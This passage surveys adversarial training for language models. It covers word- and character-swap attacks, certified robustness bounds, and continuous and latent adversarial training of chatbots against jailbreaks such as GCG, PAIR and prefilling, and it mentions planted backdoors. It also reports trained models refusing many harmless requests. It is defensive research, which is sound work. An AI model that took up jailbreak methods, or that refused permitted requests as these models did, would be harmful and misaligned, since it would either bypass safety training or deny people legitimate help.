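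HotFlip, the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues, uses this score for single characters. It combines several changes with a beam search. At each step, it keeps the ten most promising altered texts, recomputes their gradients and extends each by one more change. Changing at most 10% of the characters, it made a news classifier misclassify more than 90% of the articles tested with at least 90% confidence.

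Beam search was too slow for training, so Ebrahimi and colleagues computed the gradient once and made all the highest-scoring changes together, altering 20% of the characters. This training cut the success rate of the beam-search attack from 98.2% to 69.3%, more than perturbing character embeddings did, and lowered the error rate on clean articles from 8.27% to 7.65%. Ebrahimi and colleagues attributed the attack's remaining success to its being stronger than the one used in training.

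Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, made a similar approach practical for whole words. Earlier attacks ranked words for replacement by deleting each one in turn and rerunning the model, which could take hundreds of runs for a long review. Their method, A2T, ranks all the words at once by the size of the gradient at each embedding, then replaces them with synonyms in that order, one at a time. It rejects a synonym if the part of speech changes or if the new text is too different from the original, as measured by a small language model.

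A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, while TextFooler, a widely used earlier attack, took 17,268. At six seconds per review, A2T is still too slow to run at every training step, so Yoo and Qi attacked a fifth of the training texts before each pass through the data and trained on the clean and altered texts together. The altered texts therefore target a slightly outdated version of the model, whereas the images in PGD training target the current one. Attacking a larger share of the texts didn't make the model more robust.

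With BERT, the training reduced A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 12.7% on IMDB and from 25.4% to 11.5% on Yelp reviews. On SNLI, an inference task like MNLI, the rate fell from 53.3% to 15.6%. The same attack supplied the training examples, so these figures show only that the model learned to resist that attack.

*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) introduced a gradient-based synonym attack that was about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier attack, with similar success. For training, it combined the attack with logit pairing. Other additions to adversarial training that had worked well for images worsened results on text.

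### Swaps that change the prediction most

The searches above look for word swaps that raise the label loss. Park, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, applied a version of virtual adversarial training to words. They looked instead for swaps that most change the model's own prediction, so the method also works on unlabeled text.

As with images, the gradient of the divergence is zero at the unchanged input, so it can't be used to score swaps. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by sharpening the clean prediction: they raise each probability to a power and rescale the results to add up to one. Squaring the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) turns them into (0.99, 0.01). The sharpened prediction differs from the model's actual prediction on the same text, so the gradient is no longer zero and can be used to score the swaps.

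For each text, the method picks a quarter of the tokens at random. A masked language model, which predicts the word that fits a given position, supplies ten candidate replacements for each chosen token. The method selects the highest-scoring candidate at every position and makes all the swaps at once. Training then penalizes the divergence between the sharpened prediction on the original text and the prediction on the altered text.

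With ten labeled examples per class, this raised BERT's accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2% on AG News, which contains news articles on four topics, and from 58.2% to 65.3% on questions from Yahoo! Answers. Choosing replacements at random from the same candidates gave 83.8% and 63.2%. The search therefore accounts for about a third of the gain, and the rest comes from consistency training with plausible replacements. With 2,500 labeled examples per class, the full method's gains shrank to 0.7 and 0.2 points.

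Park and colleagues also tested their method on ANLI, a set of inference questions that people wrote to fool language models. Test accuracy rose from 49.7% for RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning to 57.4% with their method, about the same as SMART's 57.1%. None of these tests included an attacker who swaps words, so they support the method as a regulariser but provide little evidence of its value as a defence.

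### Training on the region between synonyms

Another approach avoids choosing among separate words. It trains on weighted averages of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms:

v = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₖeₖ,

where each e is the embedding of an allowed word and the weights a are non-negative and add up to one. If one weight is 1 and the others are 0, v is the embedding of a real word. Other weights give points in between. Together these points form the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the allowed words.

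Because the weights can change gradually, a gradient search can look for the most damaging mixture at every position at once, without trying every possible sentence. A text of 20 words with six allowed words at each position has only 120 weights to adjust.

Two methods use this region. Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (2020) is named after the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random weights that add up to one. ASCC (2021) trains the model to withstand the worst embedding in the region. Both still perturb embeddings, but only within the region set by the allowed synonyms, whereas FreeLB perturbs them within a ball of radius ε regardless of which words are nearby.

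A model that withstands every point in the region also withstands every allowed sentence. However, as with PGD on images, the search may miss the worst point. The region also contains mixtures that don't correspond to any possible text, and training to protect against them may reduce accuracy.

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compared these methods with others on IMDB. A network trained with ASCC classified 84.8% of clean reviews correctly and 74% to 75.5% under three synonym attacks. The same kind of network without protection scored 89.7% on clean reviews and less than 3% under attack. The benefit was much smaller with BERT. The TextFooler attack cut accuracy to 10.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 19.4% with ASCC and 28.0% with Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble.

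### Proving that no allowed swap works

Jia and colleagues used interval bound propagation to certify that no allowed word changes could alter the classifier's prediction for a text. The method calculates lower and upper bounds on each number in the network across all those changes.

The method first finds an interval for each coordinate of the word embeddings. If the first coordinate is 0.2 for one allowed synonym, 0.5 for another and something in between for the rest, its interval is 0.2 to 0.5. Together, the intervals form a box that contains the embeddings of all the allowed synonyms. The method then carries the intervals through the network. Multiplying the interval from 0.2 to 0.5 by a weight of −2 gives −1.0 to −0.4, and the ends swap because the weight is negative. If another input contributes between 0.1 and 0.3, the sum lies between −0.9 and −0.1.

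Similar rules cover the other operations. The product of two uncertain numbers lies between the smallest and largest of the four results from multiplying an endpoint of one interval by an endpoint of the other. For a classifier with two classes, the calculation ends with an interval for the score. If the whole interval is on the correct side of zero, no combination of allowed synonyms can change the answer. The calculation takes a single pass, even for a review with 10³¹ versions.

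If the interval crosses zero, the text may still be safe, because the bounds can be too wide. One reason is that intervals don't capture how numbers depend on each other. Suppose one unit multiplies the coordinate above by −2 and another multiplies it by 2. Their intervals are −1.0 to −0.4 and 0.4 to 1.0. The two outputs always sum to zero, but adding their intervals gives −0.6 to 0.6.

Each layer can widen the intervals. If the absolute weights going into each unit add up to 2, each layer doubles the width. After 12 layers, the number in BERT-base, an interval 0.3 wide would grow to more than 1,200, even if the true values hardly varied. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, note that the bounds can loosen exponentially with depth, which makes them a poor fit for transformers.

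Jia and colleagues reduced the looseness by training on the bound itself. Their loss combines the ordinary loss with the highest loss that the intervals allow,

(1 − κ) · ordinary loss + κ · upper bound on the loss.

Both κ and the size of the boxes start at zero and grow during training. The network also learns to rearrange the word vectors so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes.

The networks were small by today's standards, and the simplest averaged the word vectors. Certified training reached 75% accuracy on both IMDB and SNLI under an attack that searched for damaging synonyms. Ordinary training reached 8% on IMDB and 41% on SNLI, and adding altered texts to the training data raised these to 35% and 71%. The share of texts with a proof can't be higher than the accuracy under attack, since a proof rules out every successful attack that uses the allowed word changes.

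Zhao and colleagues extended certification to deeper networks by using intervals only in a shallow first stage. This stage turns the text into a vector, and the intervals limit how far any allowed swap can move it. The rest of the network classifies many copies of the vector with random Gaussian noise added, and the most common answer wins. This technique, randomised smoothing, also comes with a guarantee. With two classes, the answer can't change unless the vector moves further than

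R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. If σ is 1 and p is 0.9, R is about 1.28. If the intervals show that no swap moves the vector by more than 1, the text is certified. The network has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, so the proof holds with a chosen level of confidence, not with certainty.

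Training lowers the limit on movement to below R. On IMDB, this method certified 76.5% of the reviews as correctly classified and safe from allowed swaps, 7.2 points more than the next best method.

### Recent claims of certified accuracy

Bouri and Saoud used a different bound. For each output i and input number j, their Growth Bound Matrix contains a value Mᵢⱼ that the slope of the output can never exceed in size. If swaps change the inputs by amounts δⱼ, output i can change by at most

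Mᵢ₁|δ₁| + Mᵢ₂|δ₂| + … + Mᵢₙ|δₙ|.

If a swap changes 300 embedding numbers by up to 0.1 each, and no slope exceeds 0.01, the output can change by at most 0.3. Ten such swaps could change it by up to 3. Training adds the sum of all the entries in M to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive overall. Training this way took 25 seconds per pass through IMDB for a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions, compared with almost five minutes for interval training.

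Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, added a penalty on curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their new bound is the sum above plus a second term:

½ · (sum over all pairs j, k of Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|),

where Tᵢⱼₖ limits the second derivatives. They describe the result as a tighter guarantee, but the first sum is already a valid limit, because M bounds the slopes everywhere. Adding a term that can't be negative can only make the limit looser. The extra penalty might still help training, but for any given network the new formula can't certify a text that the old one doesn't.

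The reported "certified robust accuracy" was 84.3% on IMDB for the Growth Bound Matrix and 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers for S-GBT. Both figures match the accuracy under a single attack, PSO, which searches over combinations of synonyms, and are not the share of texts proven robust. Two other attacks reduced the accuracy of the BiLSTM trained with the Growth Bound Matrix to 76.8% and 77.8% on IMDB.

The two figures also aren't comparable. S-GBT's accuracy under attack counts only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, whereas the 2025 paper attacked a random sample of test texts. On Yahoo! Answers, S-GBT's convolutional network (CNN), which processes short runs of neighbouring words, had a clean accuracy of only 63.3%. Its reported 90.7% under attack is therefore about 0.907 × 63.3%, or 57%, of all texts. The table gives accuracy under PSO, and its last column is S-GBT's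 reported figure multiplied by its clean accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Interval training | ASCC | Growth Bound Matrix | S-GBT, as reported | S-GBT, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 75.9% | 74.5% | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 67.6% | 75.5% | 84.3% | 92.4% | 82% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 54.8% | 58.5% | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| Yahoo! Answers, BiLSTM | 47.0% | 61.9% | 68.6% | 89.8% | 60% |

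If the earlier figures count all sampled texts, S-GBT did worse than the Growth Bound Matrix in all four settings. The same calculation gives the same result for the other two attacks.

Neither method proves much about a BiLSTM, because both compute the bound only for the last step in each reading direction. Swapping a word near the middle of a review affects the output through many earlier steps, which the bound doesn't cover.

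The Growth Bound Matrix may still be a good practical defence. Bouri and Saoud found that it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 90.6% on 500 IMDB reviews, with clean accuracy unchanged at 92.1%. A gain this large should be tested with an adaptive attack, because TextFooler chooses which words to replace by measuring changes in the model's confidence, and it could fail simply because the confidence barely moves until the answer flips. Results were weaker for S4, a newer type of network for long sequences, which scored between 42.6% and 52.6% under three attacks.

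### Do the swaps keep the right label?

All these methods assume that an allowed swap doesn't change the correct answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this for character changes by having at least three crowd workers label each of 600 news articles, half of them altered to fool the classifier. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean articles and 85.71% on the altered ones, so the changes rarely hid the topic. People can usually guess the word behind a typing error, but Ebrahimi and colleagues expected replacing whole words to change the meaning far more often.

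For whole words, Jia and colleagues based their synonym lists on those of Alzantot and colleagues (2018), who had asked people to judge attacked texts. The participants found these texts similar to the originals and gave them the same labels. This is reassuring, but an attack typically stops once the prediction changes, so many words stay the same. The judgments may therefore not apply to the full perturbation set, which also contains texts in which every word with a synonym has changed.

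Small errors in the lists can add up in such texts, so a list that seems safe for single swaps may not be safe for a whole review. The real figures are unknown, but if each swap had a 1% chance of changing the label, independently of the others, the label would stay the same 82% of the time after 20 swaps and only 13% of the time after 200.

One of Bouri and Saoud's examples is a positive review of a comedy about funeral directors. Changing "belated" to "overdue", "congratulations" to "felicitations" and a few other words made the model classify it as negative. A reader would still see the review as positive, but would notice odd phrases such as "funerary directors" and "worth the waiting". In another example, "masterful" became "proficient", which is weaker praise.

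Yoo and Qi's results suggest that swaps that change a sentence's meaning can harm training. They tried a variant of A2T that takes its replacements from a masked language model instead of a synonym list. A masked language model predicts words that fit the sentence, so it may well replace "good" with "bad". BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB was 94.0% with ordinary training, 94.5% with synonyms and 93.1% with the language model's replacements. On SNLI, the figures were 90.3%, 90.2% and 87.9%, in the same order.

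Park and colleagues also took candidate replacement words from a masked language model, but accuracy rose. Swapping "good" for "bad" rarely changes the topic of a news article, which may be why such swaps did no harm in news classification. That wouldn't explain the gain on ANLI, where changing a single word can reverse the answer.

Bad swaps also distort measurements of robustness. If a swap changes the meaning of a text, a good model should change its answer, but the test counts this as a successful attack. On IMDB, the language-model attack succeeded more often against RoBERTa (81.5%) than against BERT (76.6%), although RoBERTa is generally more accurate. Yoo and Qi suspect that RoBERTa more often gave the correct answer for the changed text.

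Stricter rules avoid some of these errors but also exclude legitimate swaps. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to words, they required the two words to have very similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they ruled out common function words. With one or two swaps, they could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Some of these swaps were still doubtful, such as changing "exudes none of the charm" to "infuses none of the charm". On IMDB, A2T fooled an ordinarily trained BERT in 42.9% of its attacks, while TextFooler fooled the same model in 85.0%. The two methods check swaps and search for them differently. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with the rules for which swaps were allowed.

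### Changes that aren't on the list

A synonym list also leaves out most of the ways to rewrite a sentence. Replacing words with synonyms keeps the number of words and their order, so it excludes paraphrases, insertions and deletions. It excludes typing errors too, unless someone adds the misspelled words to the list. A proof for synonyms therefore doesn't cover these changes, though Jia and colleagues note that paraphrases, typing errors and added distracting text can all make a model fail.

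Bouri and Saoud defend the focus on synonyms by arguing that spell checkers can often correct altered characters and that paraphrasing attacks typically change the meaning. The first point has some force, because the character changes in HotFlip's tests always produced strings outside the model's vocabulary, which a spell checker could detect. The second applies to automatic paraphrasing tools, but a person can easily rephrase a complaint or an insult without changing its meaning.

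Even an attacker who only swaps words may use a different synonym list from the defender's. Bouri and Saoud themselves call it unrealistic to assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, raise the same objection and propose a method that needs no list or search. For each text, the method finds the direction in which the model's internal representations of the tokens vary most, and removes the component along that direction from every representation before classification. They hypothesize that attacks exploit such dominant directions, so spreading the information more evenly leaves fewer weak spots. The method removes only one direction because removing more sharply reduced accuracy on clean text.

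## Continuous adversarial training of generative language models

Miyato and colleagues proposed embedding perturbations only as a regulariser. In 2024, several groups began using them to defend generative language models, an approach called continuous adversarial training. Attackers still have to type words, so the defence works only if a model that withstands perturbed embeddings also withstands changed words. Continuous adversarial training also includes perturbing a model's internal activations.

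### What changes when the output is text

A generative model writes its answer one token at a time. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The loss on an answer, −log p(y | x), is therefore the sum of the losses on its tokens.

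Refusal is the behaviour that researchers usually want to keep stable. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, but a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around this training, can still make them comply. A refusal can take many forms, so no single answer can serve as the correct label. Most attacks are instead targeted, meaning that they search for the change to the prompt that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that another language model judges to have produced what the attacker wants.

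Three attacks appear in many of the experiments below. GCG appends a string of tokens to the request and uses gradients to choose them, much as HotFlip uses gradients to choose characters. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly, and AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. These searches are slow. For example, a string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 has about 10¹⁰² possible versions, and GCG runs the model thousands of times to find a good one.

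*HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, introduced R2D2, the historical baseline, which runs GCG during training. It was the first adversarial training method to protect a generative model against several kinds of attack. The trained model could still hold a useful conversation, as it outscored the larger Koala 13B on MT-Bench. But each adversarial example took 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, even though R2D2 saves work by refreshing its attacks only every few training steps.

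### Moving embeddings towards a harmful answer

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, kept R2D2's training goal but replaced its attack. Their method, CAT, looks up the embeddings of the tokens in a harmful request and perturbs them in ten steps:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(y_harm | x + δ)),

where y_harm is a harmful answer from the training data and α is the step size. No token's embedding may move further than ε, which is 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. The attack takes 10 forward and 10 backward passes.

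The training step then minimises a loss with three terms:

−log p(y_safe | x + δ) + log p(y_harm | x + δ) − log p(y_u | x_u).

The "toward" term raises the probability of a safe answer, which in the experiments is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The "away" term lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The last term is an ordinary loss on a harmless prompt x_u and its answer y_u from a collection of chatbot conversations. Without it, a model could do well on the other two terms by refusing everything.

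The away term has no lower limit. Reducing the harmful answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does reducing it from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²¹, even though the second reduction makes no practical difference. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cutoffs for the toward and away terms. Once a term falls below its cutoff, its gradient shrinks to a thousandth of its normal size.

### A version that needs no harmless data

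Their other method, CAPO, adapts preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. It compares the model under attack with the original model p₀ on the clean request:

h = log [p(y_safe | x + δ) / p₀(y_safe | x)] − log [p(y_harm | x + δ) / p₀(y_harm | x)].

Training minimises (h − 1/(2β))², where β sets how far the model should move. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of this loss, which would push h away from its target.) Suppose the original model is ten times as likely to give the safe answer as the harmful one. With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so under attack the trained model should be 10 × e² ≈ 74 times as likely to give the safe answer. Overshooting the target also raises the loss. This penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, so CAPO needs no harmless conversations.

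The original model always receives the clean request. When Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed its input too, using a closely related loss, training became unstable.

### Results on five models

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points.

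| Model | GCG, original | GCG, CAT | GCG, CAPO | PAIR, original | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 5% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 15% | 0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 25% | 5% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 17.5% | 20% | 90% | 77.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 5% | – | 10% | 0% | – |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% | 0% | 0% | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |

The models were not trained on GCG or PAIR attacks, so some protection carries over from attacks on embeddings to attacks in words. It carries over less reliably to PAIR, which rewrites the whole request. CAT gave no protection against PAIR on Phi-3-Mini and little on Mistral. The Zephyr figures for PAIR are uncertain because the paper's chart shows 0% for CAT and 60% for R2D2, while its text gives 10% and 40%.

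The perturbations seem to be responsible for the protection. Gemma became no more robust when Xhonneux and colleagues trained it with the CAPO loss but without an attack. They also found that versions of Gemma with a lower loss under the embedding attack had a lower loss under GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four versions.

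Training with R2D2 took 166 million forward and backward passes in total. CAPO took 553,000, or 299 times fewer, and CAT took 234,000, or about 700 times fewer. One weight update took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with either continuous method, though R2D2 used four times as many examples per update.

Xhonneux and colleagues also noticed that R2D2 and their own models tended to refuse commands but answer the same requests when phrased politely, whether or not the requests were harmful. Most of the training requests were commands, so the models had partly learned to react to the grammar. Zephyr trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless commands, compared with 97.5% for CAT and 72.5% for CAPO. Widely used knowledge tests had not revealed this problem because researchers usually run them without the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking in a conversation.

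### Why perturbed embeddings can help against changed tokens

Fu and Wang (2026) gave the first theoretical account of this transfer in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They studied a much simpler model, a transformer with a single attention layer and no nonlinear functions. Its prompt contains N examples of a linear relationship, each with an input and the correct output, followed by a new input. The model has to predict the new output from the examples alone.

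An embedding matrix first transforms the inputs. In training, the adversary moves the embedding of each example by up to ε. In testing, the attacker changes the inputs themselves, moving the last M of them by up to ρ, much as a jailbreak can add tokens to the end of a request. Fu and Wang proved that the expected squared error under this attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1).

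The σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. O(·) omits constant factors. Increasing ε lowers the bound, so perturbing embeddings during training can limit the damage from changed inputs.

The reason is easiest to see with one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and a very long prompt. The embedding matrix is then a single number w, and the trained model's prediction is the correct one multiplied by

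w² / (w² + ε²).

With w = 1 and ε = 0, the prediction is correct. With ε = 1, the prediction is half the correct value, and the attacker's changes to the examples have half as much effect. Training has made the model less sensitive to its prompt in general, so it responds less to changes in the input as well as changes in the embedding.

The same formula shows that the bound is a weak guarantee. As ε grows, the prediction shrinks to zero, which makes it immune to attack but useless. The O(1) term allows for that error. Doubling w also cancels the effect of doubling ε, so the bound improves with ε only if the embeddings don't grow to match. Miyato and colleagues had solved this problem by normalising the embeddings.

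The theorem also leaves out the many layers, nonlinear attention and text answers that make up most of a language model's complexity. Fu and Wang argue that real embeddings are also a linear transformation, since looking up a token amounts to multiplying its one-hot vector by the embedding matrix. Swapping a token changes the one-hot input by a distance of √2, which a limit on ρ could cover. But the theorem assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution, and one-hot vectors don't. The account makes the transfer plausible but doesn't predict how strong it will be in a chatbot.

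Fu and Wang's bound is lower when the singular values are neither very large nor very small, so they added a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT. On Llama 2, this cut GCG's success rate from 23.6% to 15.6% with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. On Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate rose from 12.6% to 16.4%, but the model won 65% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, up from 37%. On Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from 46% to 30%, with no clear gain in robustness. The new version also gave the adversarial loss a fifth of the weight it had in CAT, which may explain the better answers on Vicuna. Changing the strength of the penalty made little difference.

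### Perturbing internal activations

The embeddings are only the first of a model's internal representations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, applied the perturbation deeper in the network. If f computes the activations at some layer and g computes the output from them, the training problem is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ].

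They were worried about failures that developers don't know about and so can't write training examples for, rather than about an attacker who could reach inside the model. Deeper layers represent more abstract concepts, so a small perturbation there may trigger a failure that would otherwise take a very unusual prompt.

To test this, Casper and colleagues planted backdoors (hidden triggers that produce a wrong output) in models, then trained the models on clean data. On ImageNet, they also measured the improvement in the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Perturbing activations gave a 68% larger improvement than perturbing pixels. Training on pixel perturbations made most versions of the network more vulnerable to these attacks than before.

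The advantage almost disappeared for text. In a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, perturbing activations improved the trade-off by only about 1% more than perturbing embeddings. Casper and colleagues had also picked the layer that worked best, which favours their method. In some settings, training with either kind of perturbation made a generative model more responsive to its backdoor.

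Those perturbations only pushed the model away from the right output. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) instead pushed it towards a specific harmful answer, as CAT does. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own budget, and only at the prompt's token positions. Untargeted perturbations did about as well as the targeted ones against some attacks and much worse against others.

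They combined this with embedding perturbations and refusal training, which teaches the model to prefer refusals over harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer.

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% |
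| With embedding and activation perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% |

This table doesn't separate the effect of perturbing activations from that of perturbing embeddings. For Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained with embedding perturbations alone, and adding activation perturbations gave the best average robustness. The combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure for Llama 2, with over 700 times fewer passes through the model and about 36 times fewer GPU hours.

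### Low-rank training

Continuous attacks need little computation compared with GCG, but He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that an eight-step attack still accounts for about two thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training. They reduce both the attack's computation and the number of weights to train.

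Their method freezes the model and learns a small correction to its activations h at one layer:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh).

The r rows of R pick out r directions in the activations. The correction replaces the values along those directions with new ones, Wh + b, and leaves everything else unchanged. Because r is small, the number of trained parameters averages only 0.0118% of the number in the model. To speed up the attack, He and colleagues remove the least important quarter of the feed-forward neurons from a copy of the model, compute the perturbation on that copy, and then apply it to the full model.

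Together these changes cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average, but made the models somewhat less robust. In a Llama 3.1 8B classifier of film reviews, GCG's success rate was 97% without a defence, 2% after full latent adversarial training, 8% after CAT and 15% after training with these changes. On a smaller model, removing a quarter of the neurons raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%, but removing half raised it to 89%, because the perturbations no longer transferred to the full model. All of these tests used classifiers, so it is unknown how well the method protects a model that writes text.

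### Covering more ways to ask

All of these methods search for perturbations around a fixed set of requests, but a rewording of the same request may lie far outside the region they cover. *MixAT* (2025), by Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, therefore combines embedding perturbations with changes to the words themselves, such as paraphrases or tokens found by GCG.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that this still isn't enough, because trained models may resist an elaborate attack but comply when someone puts the request in the past tense or translates it into another language. They attribute such failures to training that either misses the worst perturbation near a training prompt or lacks prompts that resemble what people will actually ask. Earlier methods had worked mainly on finding the worst perturbation.

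Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates the missing prompts with a diffusion language model. Unlike an ordinary language model, which predicts an answer from a prompt, a diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can also propose prompts that would naturally lead to a given answer. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective. They then ran CAT on these 1,600 prompts, replacing its loss on harmless conversations with a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on those conversations close to the original ones. They limited the embedding perturbations only by the number of search steps, not by size.

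The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 100 new harmful requests. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion language model. In the last column, a request counts as broken if any attack succeeded, including repeated sampling of the unchanged request.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
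| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT needs both generated prompts and embedding perturbations. Training on generated prompts without the perturbations left the model vulnerable to best-of-N attacks, and CAT without generated prompts left it vulnerable to inpainting attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after DAT, compared with 93% after CAT and 75% after MixAT.

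Almost all of DAT's advantage is against inpainting, the attack most like its training data. It did about as well as MixAT against the other attacks. None of these attacks specifically tests the changes of tense or language that motivated the method. Still, the variety and quality of the training prompts clearly mattered. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut inpainting's success rate from 54% to 22%. When both versions were equally willing to answer safe prompts, the model trained on the 16 most effective prompts resisted 78% of inpainting attacks, compared with 39% for the model trained on the 16 least effective ones.

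Hu and colleagues also prove that the average loss on generated prompts differs from the average loss on real prompts by at most 2Mη, where M is the largest possible loss and η is the average total variation distance between the two distributions of prompts. The theorem requires M to be finite, but the away term has no lower limit, and DAT removes the cutoff that CAT used to bound it. The theorem therefore gives no usable guarantee for the method as they ran it, although better generated prompts should still help, as the experiments suggest.

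### Giving harder examples more weight

Generating new prompts changes what the model trains on. WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keeps the same prompts and attacks but changes how much each example counts. CAT averages the loss over all examples, so a few requests on which the model remains weak can get lost among many easy ones. WARDEN instead minimises the worst weighted average, over all weightings within a set KL divergence of equal weights. The resulting loss is, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the examples,

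τ · log( average of exp(L/τ) ),

where L is the loss on an example. This gives each example a weight proportional to exp(L/τ). If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 55% of the weight with τ = 10 and 88% with τ = 1. WARDEN either learns τ along with the model or recalculates it at each training step.

The largest gain was on Mistral-7B, where recalculating τ lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack against CAPO from 44% to 21%. But the CAPO baseline was unusually weak. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues had retrained it from public code, and GCG succeeded against it on 55% of requests, compared with the 20% that Xhonneux and colleagues reported for a Mistral model.

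Smaller gains are hard to tell from chance. On Llama 3 8B, WARDEN with recalculated τ lowered CAT's average from 6.25% to 4.5%. But the publicly released CAT version of that model scored 1.25%, so the two CAT models differed by more than WARDEN's improvement. The tests again used only 40 requests.

More weight on hard examples can also increase refusals. With learned τ, the Llama 3 model resisted every attack but answered only 65% of harmless requests, down from 100%. On Zephyr, the version of CAPO with recalculated τ answered 47.5%, down from 97.5%. With MixAT on Llama 3, however, WARDEN lowered the attack success rate from 3.1% to 1.25% and raised the share of harmless requests answered from 90% to 100%.

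### Recovering after an unsafe start

CAT and DAT teach the model to begin with a refusal. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) tested what happens when the model has already begun to comply, by giving the DAT version of Qwen2.5-14B the first few tokens of a harmful answer. When given eight tokens, it never refused outright. It complied in a minority of cases, and in most others it stopped or repeated meaningless text.

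Training on a fixed refusal gives the model little guidance in such cases, because it adjusts the probability of each token in "Sorry, I can't do that.", and the model never reaches those positions once it has written a different opening. The away term does cover a harmful answer, but it only makes the answer's next token less likely and provides no target for what the model should write instead.

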